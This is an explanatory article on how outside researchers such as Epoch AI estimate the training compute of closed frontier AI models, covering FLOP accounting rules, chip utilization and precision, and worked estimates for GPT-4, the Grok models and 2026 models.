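# Estimating the training compute and cost of closed frontier AI models

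## What training compute is and why outsiders estimate it

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that computers do to produce an AI model. Until about 2022, the leading developers usually published this number or enough information to work it out, but most have since stopped. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now sell access to models without disclosing their size, training compute or cost, so outsiders estimate these figures from whatever evidence they can find. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, is the most prolific of these outsiders. It keeps public databases of more than 3,200 models and of the chips, data centres and companies behind them. Forecasters use its estimates to project AI progress, and several laws impose requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

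### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. The parameters start out random, so the model's first output is gibberish. The training software feeds in text in batches of tokens (words or pieces of words), measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A training run is this process from the first batch to the last. Training runs for leading models now involve tens of trillions of tokens and take more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

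Nearly all of the work consists of multiplications and additions. Each is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, gives a count in an appendix. It allows two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, for each token while the model makes its prediction, then triples that to cover the correction of the parameters afterwards. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, so the total is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.1×10^23 FLOP. The count leaves out one component of the model, the attention operation, because it typically adds less than 10 percent.

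With numbers this large, the exponent matters most. Each increase of one in the exponent is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. For GPT-4, the 2023 successor to GPT-3, there is only an estimate. Epoch AI puts it at about 2.1×10^25 FLOP, based on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run. That is about 67 times GPT-3's figure, or a little under two orders of magnitude more. Epoch AI estimates xAI's Grok 4 at roughly 5×10^26 FLOP, about 1,600 times GPT-3's figure. An estimate can be wrong by a factor of two and still be within an order of magnitude of the true figure.

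Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of data. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to shape the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes pretraining on public and licensed data, followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the model's answers guide further changes to its parameters. GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exams, on average, before and after the reinforcement learning, so pretraining seems to have supplied most of that ability. Reinforcement learning has since become a larger part of training, so a compute count that covers only pretraining leaves out more than it used to.

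### Chips and utilization

Developers run this arithmetic on AI chips, which are processors that perform many multiplications and additions at the same time. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known, but Google has TPUs and Amazon has Trainium. The manufacturer states each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. People often confuse this unit with FLOP, which measures the total amount of computation rather than its speed. The difference is like that between miles per hour and miles.

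No large training run gets near its chips' peak speed. Chips have to wait for data from memory, and some sit idle while the thousands working on one model exchange results over a network. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a run achieves, and Epoch AI puts it at around 30 to 50 percent for large runs. Nvidia's V100, the chip on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. At that speed, a single V100 would need about 80 years to perform GPT-3's 3.1×10^23 FLOP. At 30 percent utilization it would need about 265 years, which is why developers use thousands of chips at once, and why anyone estimating a run's FLOP from its chips needs a figure for utilization.

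Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is a poor way to measure computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. For example, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series, Venkat Somala and Josh You estimated that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent more than in the quarter before. Measured in H100-equivalents, shipments doubled to 2 million, a larger increase because the newer chips were faster.

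### Why compute is worth knowing

Training compute matters because it affects what a model can do. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, which show that when a developer trains models in the same way and changes only the scale, prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute rises. For GPT-4, OpenAI used the form L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text), C is training compute, b is a negative number that sets how fast the loss falls, and c is a floor that no amount of compute gets below. OpenAI fitted the curve to runs that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. Shortly after the full run began, it used the curve to accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss.

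Forecasts of particular skills were less accurate. OpenAI also predicted the share of programming problems that GPT-4 would solve, and the prediction was accurate except on the easiest group, where GPT-4 solved fewer than predicted. On another task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

It also matters whether developers train "in the same way," because better data or methods can give one developer a far more capable model from the same compute. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model whose developers pruned and curated the training data to get results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Compute is a better guide to capability among similar models of a similar date than across years and developers.

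Compute is also practical to watch because training on this scale takes equipment that is expensive and hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the leading machines have doubled in performance every nine months, in hardware cost every year and in power requirements every 13 months. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. Even if a company leaves a number out of a technical report, a site like that still needs permits, power and buildings that satellites can photograph.

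### From published figures to estimates

The modern practice of tabulating training compute began at OpenAI, which now withholds its own figures. *AI and compute* (2018) argued that compute is "unusually quantifiable" among the inputs to AI progress and plotted it for well-known systems from 2012 onwards. Compute in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold. Where a paper described the model in enough detail, OpenAI's researchers counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the peak speed, and assumed a utilization of about a third. They aimed to be accurate within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, the image-recognition system that opens the series, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days (an older unit equal to 8.64×10^19 FLOP; GPT-3 took about 3,600 of them).

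They estimated compute only for systems whose developers had given enough information, and in most cases they checked the result with those developers.

Academic researchers then assembled larger datasets of the same sort and found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months between 2012 and 2022. That is about fourfold growth a year, compared with the roughly tenfold growth OpenAI had found. These datasets became Epoch AI's database of models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, as updated in September 2025, gives growth of 4.4 times a year since 2010, still close to the academic figure. For frontier language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about five times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval from four to six.

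In those years, anyone compiling such a table could still copy many entries directly from the developers. OpenAI had published its own calculation for GPT-3. It also supplied measurements of its chips' actual speed and power draw for *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), a study of the energy that training consumes. As late as 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* listed parameters, tokens and training FLOP for GPT-3 and four model families from Google and its sister company DeepMind. The largest of those models, PaLM, took 2.5×10^24 FLOP to train.

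OpenAI stopped disclosing training compute with GPT-4 in March 2023. Citing competition and safety, it wrote that its technical report would contain "no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute" or several other matters. The report's scaling charts plot compute on the horizontal axis, but OpenAI rescaled it so that GPT-4 equals 1, so the charts show only how much less compute the other models used. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* reported complaints from AI researchers that week, but OpenAI's competitors have largely followed its example.

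*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose, graded 13 companies on 100 points of information, nine of them about compute. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on compute, and Google and xAI scored one point each. Only IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute of the final training run, the one that produces the released model. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave a figure of 6×10^23 FLOP in 2024 but none in 2025. Meta, whose models anyone can download, published no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025). Wan and colleagues observe that the developers of the models that probably took the most compute disclose the least. They suspect that companies treat computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage. IBM's full marks on compute show that a developer can disclose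 if it wants to, though IBM has less to give away, since it puts the entire cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million.

Outsiders can still easily calculate the training compute of many open-weight models, but not of the latest Claude or GPT. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, has a table of models with downloadable weights, including Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives 1.7×10^24 FLOP.

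The lack of disclosure has begun to distort the public record. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which Stanford HAI attributes at least partly to frontier laboratories no longer reporting them. The record of training compute may be similarly distorted. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Given more than a year of heavy investment since then, it is likely that some developer has exceeded it and that outsiders lack the evidence to estimate the newer runs.

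Some AI developers have disclosed compute spending, in dollars, as they went public. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, disclosed their spending on compute for research and development, and Epoch AI has used those figures. Anthropic filed its prospectus in the United States on 26 October 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), the company reported $8.945 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of the year and redacted the total of its future commitments. Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that the filing gives no breakdown by chip type and no capacity in gigawatts. Anthropic also does not disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving customers. Tom's Hardware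 estimated from the published costs that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use combined, but that total is not enough to work out the cost of a single model or the FLOP used to train it.

### The evidence outsiders have

The most direct evidence of training compute is either the number of chips the developer used and how long it used them, or the size of the model and the amount of data it was trained on. Estimators can calculate a FLOP figure from either pair by multiplication. Epoch AI prefers to use model size and data where it can, because it then doesn't have to guess chip utilization. Developers of closed models seldom confirm any of these quantities, so estimators rely on press reports, remarks by executives and comparisons with similar runs. Epoch AI grades each estimate in its database by how uncertain it is. "Confident" means that the true value should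 be within a factor of 3 of the recorded one, with 90 percent probability. The factor is 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate as speculative.

When there is no usable information about the training run itself, outsiders can estimate compute from the model's performance. Anyone with access to a closed model can test it on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and compare its scores with those of models whose compute is public. This gives roughly the compute that a developer of similar skill would have needed to reach those scores. Epoch AI warns against using such estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, because the estimates are themselves based on those scores.

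The remaining source is a developer's total resources, meaning the chips it can use, the power its data centres draw and the money it spends. Governments, suppliers and investors all produce records of these. Total resources set a ceiling on any single training run, but developers also use the same chips for experiments, failed runs and serving customers. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for all these purposes combined (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Many developers rent compute, so they can use far more than they own. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI owned no significant amount of AI compute in 2024.

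## Which computation counts as training

Anyone who estimates training compute has to decide where training begins and ends. For some models the choice changes the total by a factor of ten or more.

Estimates usually count the final training run. In *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to the methods behind its database, a model's training compute includes its own pretraining and that of any existing model the developer built into it. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of a pretrained model in a separate phase, goes in its own column. A multiply-add, which combines one multiplication and one addition, counts as two FLOP because manufacturers normally count it that way when they state a chip's speed. Counting it as one would halve GPT-3's total from 3.1×10^23 to about 1.6×10^23 FLOP.

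Epoch AI does not adjust for number precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers, even though chips typically perform 8-bit operations twice as fast. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend the same treatment. They argue that a model trained in 32-bit arithmetic performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic.

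Epoch AI is less consistent about post-training. Its guide puts fine-tuning in a separate column, but *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with policy writers from Google DeepMind, describes the institute's estimates as the sum of pretraining and post-training. The difference used to be trivial because, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models until recently used about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. But for R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. That training raised the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, so a count without it would omit the training behind most of what made the model interesting.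 For recent models, training compute is best defined as the total FLOP of the final training run, including post-training, plus the FLOP used to train any base model it builds on.

That still leaves some hard cases. An imaginary model with 100 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data can show how much they matter. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, and in many recent models they are only a fraction of the total. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining takes 6×10^24 FLOP. All figures for this model and related models are illustrative.

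### Reinforcement learning

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning, the model generates long answers to problems, software scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating a token takes only a forward pass (the prediction step), at about 2 FLOP per active parameter. Learning from a token also takes a backward pass (the correction step), which brings the total to the usual 6. Developers can train on only some of the generated tokens, and if they use less than a third, generating the answers takes more compute than learning from them.

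Suppose the illustrative model generates 5 trillion tokens of answers and its developer trains it on 1 trillion of them. Generating the answers takes 1×10^24 FLOP, and training on them takes 6×10^23. The model's total is 6.0×10^24 FLOP if only pretraining counts, 6.6×10^24 if training on the answers also counts, and 7.6×10^24 if generating them counts too.

Erben and colleagues count computation as training if it directly updates the final model's parameters, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the current state of the model. They apply this test to AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. The program used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to generate each move, because it searched through many possible continuations, but only about 10^11 FLOP to train on that move. Counting only parameter updates would therefore omit more than 99 percent of the computation.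 The games were also useful mainly to the version of the program that played them, so it would be odd to treat them as an ordinary dataset.

### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Suppose a larger model, with 1 trillion active parameters, writes 1 trillion of the illustrative model's 10 trillion training tokens. Writing them takes 2×10^24 FLOP, which raises the total from the narrow figure of 6×10^24 to 8×10^24. If the developer keeps only one sample in ten, the larger model has to write 10 trillion tokens, and the total reaches 2.6×10^25, more than four times the narrow figure.

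Epoch AI leaves the compute used to generate synthetic data out of its estimates. It puts that compute at about 25 percent of pretraining compute for phi-4, a small Microsoft model that it calls a relatively extreme case. Erben and colleagues also recommend leaving out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They compare such data to human-written data, and point out that an auditor would struggle to tell which text in a dataset came from a model, let alone which model. They also want a developer that generates its own data to get the same total as one that buys it. For the EU's AI Act, however, the European Commission (2025) counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples.

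Distillation makes a much bigger difference. A small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to possible next tokens, rather than just the text the teacher writes. The compute behind the student includes its own training, the teacher's training, and the forward passes in which the teacher produces those probabilities. Suppose the illustrative model is the student, and its teacher has 1 trillion active parameters and was pretrained on 20 trillion tokens. The student's own training takes 6×10^24 FLOP. Running the teacher over the student's 10 trillion tokens takes another 2×10^25, because the teacher is ten times larger. Training the teacher took 1.2×10^26. The total is 6×10^24 FLOP if only the student's own training counts and 1.46×10^26 if all three count, about 24 times as much.

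Erben and colleagues would count the compute for running the teacher but not for training it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count both, because they think leaving out the teacher creates a loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek reported training for less than $6 million. DeepSeek improved V3 by distilling from its reasoning model R1, and that figure doesn't include R1's training, so Casper and colleagues conclude that the real cost was much greater.

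Leaving out the teacher's compute may matter less here than they suggest. DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's own base model, so V3's figure already includes most of the pretraining behind R1. If the teacher's reinforcement learning was similar in scale to R1-Zero's, it would add about a fifth to V3's total. The teacher's compute still matters when the teacher is a separate and much larger model. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute.

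### Aborted runs and shared base models

Large training runs sometimes fail, and developers stop others that are going badly. If the illustrative model's developer abandons a first attempt 40 percent of the way through and restarts from scratch, the failed attempt takes 2.4×10^24 FLOP. Counting it raises the total from 6×10^24 to 8.4×10^24 FLOP. An outsider who multiplies the number of chips by the number of days may include the failed attempt without knowing it.

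The May 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI developers, recommends leaving out discarded versions because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and treat training those versions as part of the general advance of the field. Casper and colleagues disagree. Developers sometimes train several versions and release whichever performs best, and then training the rejected versions is part of how they arrive at the released one. If the illustrative developer trained four complete candidates and released one, the broad total would be 2.4×10^25 FLOP.

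A model's training compute also depends on whether experiments are counted. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, if only the final training runs are counted, but probably more if experiments are included.

Developers also release several models built on one base. Suppose the illustrative developer makes three versions of its model, each with 1×10^24 FLOP of post-training. Each version took 1×10^24 FLOP if only the new work counts, and 7×10^24 with the base included. Both figures are reasonable for different questions, but the larger ones can't be added together because that would count the base three times. Their sum is 2.1×10^25 FLOP, while the chips performed only 9×10^24. Adding up the entries in a model database to find a developer's total compute has the same problem.

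Developers can also combine several trained models into one. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a larger one. The total is 10^26 FLOP, but they recommend counting only the largest component, or 10^25 FLOP, because combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones, though they know of no evidence that this is common.

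### Proposed accounting standards

The rest of the Frontier Model Forum's recommendations mostly reduce compute totals and paperwork. Developers may leave out small components if this changes the total by less than 5 percent. A chat model and a safety filter that work together but were never trained together have separate totals. If a developer makes many versions of one base model and several exceed a legal threshold, it should have to report only the best one in a fixed period, such as six months.

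The Forum would also leave out recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again for the backward pass. Recomputing everything would add a second forward pass and raise training compute from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 8. Casper and colleagues list this exclusion among the Forum's loopholes, along with the one for discarded versions. Their objection is weaker here because recomputation produces the same model that a developer with more memory would have trained without it, so leaving it out makes the two developers' totals comparable.

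Casper and colleagues propose seven principles. The main one is to count all the compute and technical costs that a developer spends on a project, including those of creating datasets, training teacher models and training versions it rejects. They exempt models and data that anyone can download for free, partly because their history is often impossible to reconstruct. However, regulators might still count anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start its count from zero.

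The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child abuse material from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. It is meant to avoid discouraging such work. Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions of this kind because safety work is often hard to separate from work that makes a model more capable. Because developers might pass off capability work as safety work, Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that auditors can check.

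Under their remaining principles, developers could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but would have to submit itemised reports, and regulators would regularly update the standards. Laws would also set separate thresholds for compute and for cost, since a developer can trade one for the other. For example, generating text with a model takes a lot of compute but is cheaper than paying writers, which takes none. The proposal acknowledges that it is a set of principles rather than a finished standard, and that some cases will stay unclear, such as basic research that a developer later uses in a model.

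Both proposals come from interested parties. The Forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting. Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and funded his two co-authors.

### Narrow or broad

The best argument for a narrow definition is that outsiders can estimate the compute it covers. They can sometimes work out a closed model's size and training data, or how many chips its developer used and for how long. They have almost no chance of learning how many synthetic samples the developer discarded. A narrow count also makes models easier to compare, because nobody has to decide how much of a company's earlier work to include. Under a broad definition, the compute used to train a teacher with ten students would be counted in the totals of all ten as well as its own. Erben and colleagues also point out that nobody has a reliable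 way to convert compute spent on a teacher into an improvement in its student.

A broad definition makes a compute threshold harder to evade. If a law applied above 10^25 FLOP and counted only the final run, the illustrative student model would fall below the threshold at 6×10^24 FLOP, even though the work behind it took 1.46×10^26 FLOP. A broad definition also better reflects the computation that produced the model's abilities, since the student might have been far worse without the teacher.

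Even a broader count is an imperfect guide to capability, because some FLOP improve a model much more than others. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a set of hard science questions and o1 scored 77 percent, partly because o1 also spends longer thinking about each answer. Epoch AI thinks the additional training took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, so the two models have almost the same total on either definition. It also thinks that the same amount of extra pretraining would have changed the score very little.

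The right definition depends partly on who is counting. A broad one is workable for a regulator, which can require a developer to keep records of its teacher models and abandoned runs. Outsiders studying closed models can't demand these records, so they usually have to settle for a narrow figure. For a distilled model, that figure may be a small fraction of the compute that made the model possible.

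## Estimating compute from chips and training time

If an outsider knows which chips a developer used and for how long, estimating the compute of a training run takes one line of arithmetic:

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization

Epoch AI demonstrates the method on ImageGPT, an early OpenAI model that generated images. OpenAI wrote that one version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which could mean 2,500 V100 chips for one day or 100 chips for 25 days. A V100 running at its 16-bit peak of 125×10^12 FLOP/s performs 1.08×10^19 FLOP in a day. Multiplying that by 2,500 and by a utilization of 30 percent gives 8.1×10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI had to assume both the utilization and the 16-bit arithmetic, which it inferred from the year and the developer being a major company.

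### Finding the inputs

For a closed model, the type of chip is usually the easiest input to work out. Google trains on its own TPUs, for example, so the year of a Google model suggests which generation it used. The manufacturer's documentation then gives the chip's peak speed, which differs by number format. Researchers trained MedBERT, a medical language model, on one V100 for a week, but they didn't report the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. According to Epoch AI, the missing details could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

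Utilization usually falls within a narrow range, even though it depends on engineering that outsiders can't see. An estimate that assumes 40 percent when the true figure is 30 or 50 percent is off by a third at most. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a study by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the best utilization on H100s at 40 percent in 16-bit arithmetic and 35 percent in 8-bit for trillion-parameter training runs.

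Hardware failures help explain why utilization isn't higher. Even if each network link in a new cluster of 100,000 H100s fails only once every five years on average, the cluster has so many links that the first failure would come after about 26 minutes. A developer who saves the model every 100 steps could then lose 99 steps of work, or 229 chip-days at two seconds a step. Epoch AI assumed a lower pretraining utilization than usual, 15 to 35 percent, for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

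Training time is harder to find, but Epoch AI calculated that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer could get a better result by starting later with better chips and methods. It also found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year among 38 of the largest language models released since 2020. An outsider who knows nothing else about a recent frontier run can guess a few months and probably be within a factor of two or three.

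The number of chips is usually the most uncertain input. A large developer has several clusters and may use only part of one for a given run, so even a good estimate of its total fleet leaves a wide range for the number used. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used a range of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days. The run would have taken 3.6 million chip-days at the low end of both ranges and 16.5 million at the high end, more than four times as many. The choice of utilization affects the estimate much less.

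### GPT-4

The usual figures for GPT-4 are about 25,000 A100s (the Nvidia generation before the H100), 90 to 100 days, and a utilization of 32 to 36 percent. All of them are second-hand. An A100's 16-bit peak is 312×10^12 FLOP/s. With the middle of each range, the calculation is:

- 25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 2.05×10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.05×10^11 chip-seconds × 312×10^12 FLOP/s = 6.4×10^25 FLOP at peak speed
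- 6.4×10^25 FLOP × 0.34 = 2.2×10^25 FLOP

Taking the low end of both ranges gives 1.9×10^25 FLOP, and taking the high end gives 2.4×10^25. Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1×10^25.

All these numbers seem to come from one article, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. SemiAnalysis published the article on 10 July 2023, four months after OpenAI released the model. The introduction credits "many sources" without naming any. The training details are behind a paywall, but they spread through copies and summaries. The next day, the financial news site Longport (2023) repeated the chip count, the duration and a total of 2.15×10^25 FLOP.

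That total was among the figures circulating from the start, so recalculating it from the chips and days shows only that the figures are consistent with one another. Epoch AI's figure isn't an independent check either, because it rests on second-hand reports. An Epoch AI analysis from December 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), still uses a training time of 90 to 100 days.

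In June 2024, Patel and Nishball gave a lower chip count in SemiAnalysis, about 20,000 A100s, with the same duration and the same total of 2.15×10^25 FLOP. With a fifth fewer chips, utilization would have to be between 40 and 44 percent to reach that total. The total may have come from GPT-4's size and training data, which the 2023 article also covered, rather than from the hardware figures. Many other combinations of inputs give a similar total. For example, 10,000 A100s running for six months at 40 percent utilization would also perform about 2×10^25 FLOP.

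The same hardware figures can also produce different totals. In *A Really Big Computer*, the programmer geohot (2023) calculated 3×10^25 FLOP from 25,000 A100s running for 90 days. He stated no utilization, but his total implies about 50 percent. Someone who saw only the two totals could mistake them for competing accounts of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.

Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate because it relies almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported inputs. If the reported number of chips and length of the run are right, though, the true figure is at most about three times the usual estimate, because 25,000 A100s running at full peak speed for 100 days would perform 6.7×10^25 FLOP. The estimate deserves some trust because the inputs are specific and physically reasonable, but repetition by other sources doesn't make it more reliable.

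### Grok 3 and Grok 4

The estimates for xAI's models are firmer because xAI and its founder, Elon Musk, have publicly discussed its hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, Musk wrote that Grok 3's pretraining used ten times as much compute as Grok 2's. Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus, its cluster of about 100,000 H100s in Memphis.

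These statements allow two rough calculations. Epoch AI estimates Grok 2 at 3.0×10^25 FLOP, so ten times that is 3×10^26. The hardware gives a similar result:

100,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 989×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 3.1×10^26 FLOP

The chip count comes from public reports, and 989×10^12 FLOP/s is the H100's 16-bit peak. The 90 days and the 40 percent are guesses.

Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at 4.6×10^26 FLOP, based on the training time, the available hardware, and statements from xAI and Musk. With the other inputs unchanged, the run would need to last about 135 days to reach that figure. When Musk presented Grok 3, he said it had taken 15 times as much compute as Grok 2, which would give 4.5×10^26 FLOP. However, he may have been comparing numbers of chips, and a colleague said ten times. Epoch AI labels its Grok 3 estimate "High-precision" and its GPT-4 estimate "Low-precision".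 The gap between 3×10^26 and 4.6×10^26 is small for a closed model. Both figures are also well above 10^26 FLOP, a level that no earlier model in Epoch AI's database had reached, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (Epoch AI, 2025).

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, equivalent to running 100,000 H100s for a little over 100 days. It based the estimate on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It calls xAI's statements "often vague" and warns that the result is quite uncertain.

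Reinforcement learning makes compute harder to estimate from training time because chips run much less efficiently while a model is generating answers to learn from. An hour of reinforcement learning therefore involves fewer FLOP than an hour of pretraining. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI indicated that the model had the same amount of pretraining as Grok 3, so the additional compute went into reinforcement learning. If xAI pretrained for three months on 100,000 H100s and spent another three months on reinforcement learning at between a quarter and a third of the utilization, the first stage would come to about 3×10^26 FLOP and the second to about 0.9×10^26, for a total of about 4×10^26. Applying pretraining utilization to all six months would give 6×10^26.

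Epoch AI's total for Grok 4 is about 5×10^26 FLOP, between those two figures. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the chip-hours. At the chip's 16-bit peak, 246 million H100-hours would provide 8.8×10^26 FLOP, so reaching 5×10^26 would take 57 percent utilization, more than large runs normally achieve. At the 8-bit peak, it would take only 29 percent. xAI may have done some of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, or Epoch AI may have used slightly different assumptions for the two estimates.

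### The precision trap

An H100 has a peak of about 989×10^12 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 1,979×10^12 in 8-bit. Assuming the wrong precision doubles or halves the compute estimate if the other assumptions stay the same. This problem doesn't arise for GPT-4 because the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, but precision is another unknown for any model trained on H100s or newer chips.

In practice the error is slightly smaller than a factor of two, because 8-bit runs tend to have lower utilization. With Patel and Nishball's utilization figures, 100,000 H100s perform about 3.4×10^26 FLOP in 100 days in 16-bit arithmetic and 6×10^26 in 8-bit, a factor of 1.75. If a developer uses 8-bit arithmetic for some parts of the calculation and 16-bit for others, the right figure is somewhere in between.

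The manufacturer's specifications make it easy to pick the wrong peak. Nvidia also advertises nearly 2,000×10^12 FLOP/s for the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but that figure is for a mode that skips zeros in sparse data, and developers don't normally use that mode in training. H100-equivalents can cause the same mistake because Epoch AI defines them by 8-bit peak speed. Converting them into the compute of a 16-bit run requires the lower 16-bit peak.

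When Epoch AI converts the FLOP of Chinese models into chip time, it assumes the 16-bit peak unless the developer says it trained in 8-bit. That assumption is reasonable for developers that publish technical reports, but riskier for closed developers, which don't disclose the precision they train in. If they have moved to 8-bit training without announcing it, compute estimates that start from their chips and assume 16-bit will be too low. The error may grow with Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, whose 8-bit peak is about 4.4 times their 16-bit peak.

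### Models released in 2026

Outsiders have had to guess nearly every input for the leading closed models of 2026. The best-known guesses concern Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and an OpenAI model from about the same time, code-named Spud. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on Mythos in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall supply of compute that Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP.

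Other forecasters writing online put both models near 10^27 FLOP and showed their arithmetic. They guessed that each company had one to two gigawatts of computing equipment in late 2025 and used about 300 megawatts of it for the run. That is enough power for about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. The conversion is the best-supported step, since Patel and Nishball also estimate about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s once servers and networking are included. Nobody outside the companies knows which chips they actually used, but the two options have almost the same total speed. For the H100s, the rest of the calculation is:

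- 200,000 chips × 1,979×10^12 FLOP/s = 4.0×10^20 FLOP/s at the 8-bit peak
- 4.0×10^20 FLOP/s × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day = 3.1×10^27 FLOP at peak speed
- 3.1×10^27 FLOP × 0.4 = 1.2×10^27 FLOP

The forecasters round this to 1.3×10^27. The table shows what happens to the total when one guess changes and the others stay the same.

| Guess | Value used | Alternative | Total with the alternative |
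|---|---|---|---|
| Power used for the run | 300 MW | 150 MW | 6×10^26 FLOP |
| Training time | 3 months | 6 months | 2.5×10^27 FLOP |
| Precision | 8-bit | 16-bit | 6×10^26 FLOP |
| Utilization | 40 percent | 30 percent | 9×10^26 FLOP |

All of these alternatives are plausible. For instance, a frontier run in mid-2026 would last roughly six months on Epoch AI's trend in training time. If the power, precision and utilization were all at their alternative values and the run lasted three months, the total would be 2.3×10^26 FLOP, less than half the estimate for Grok 4.

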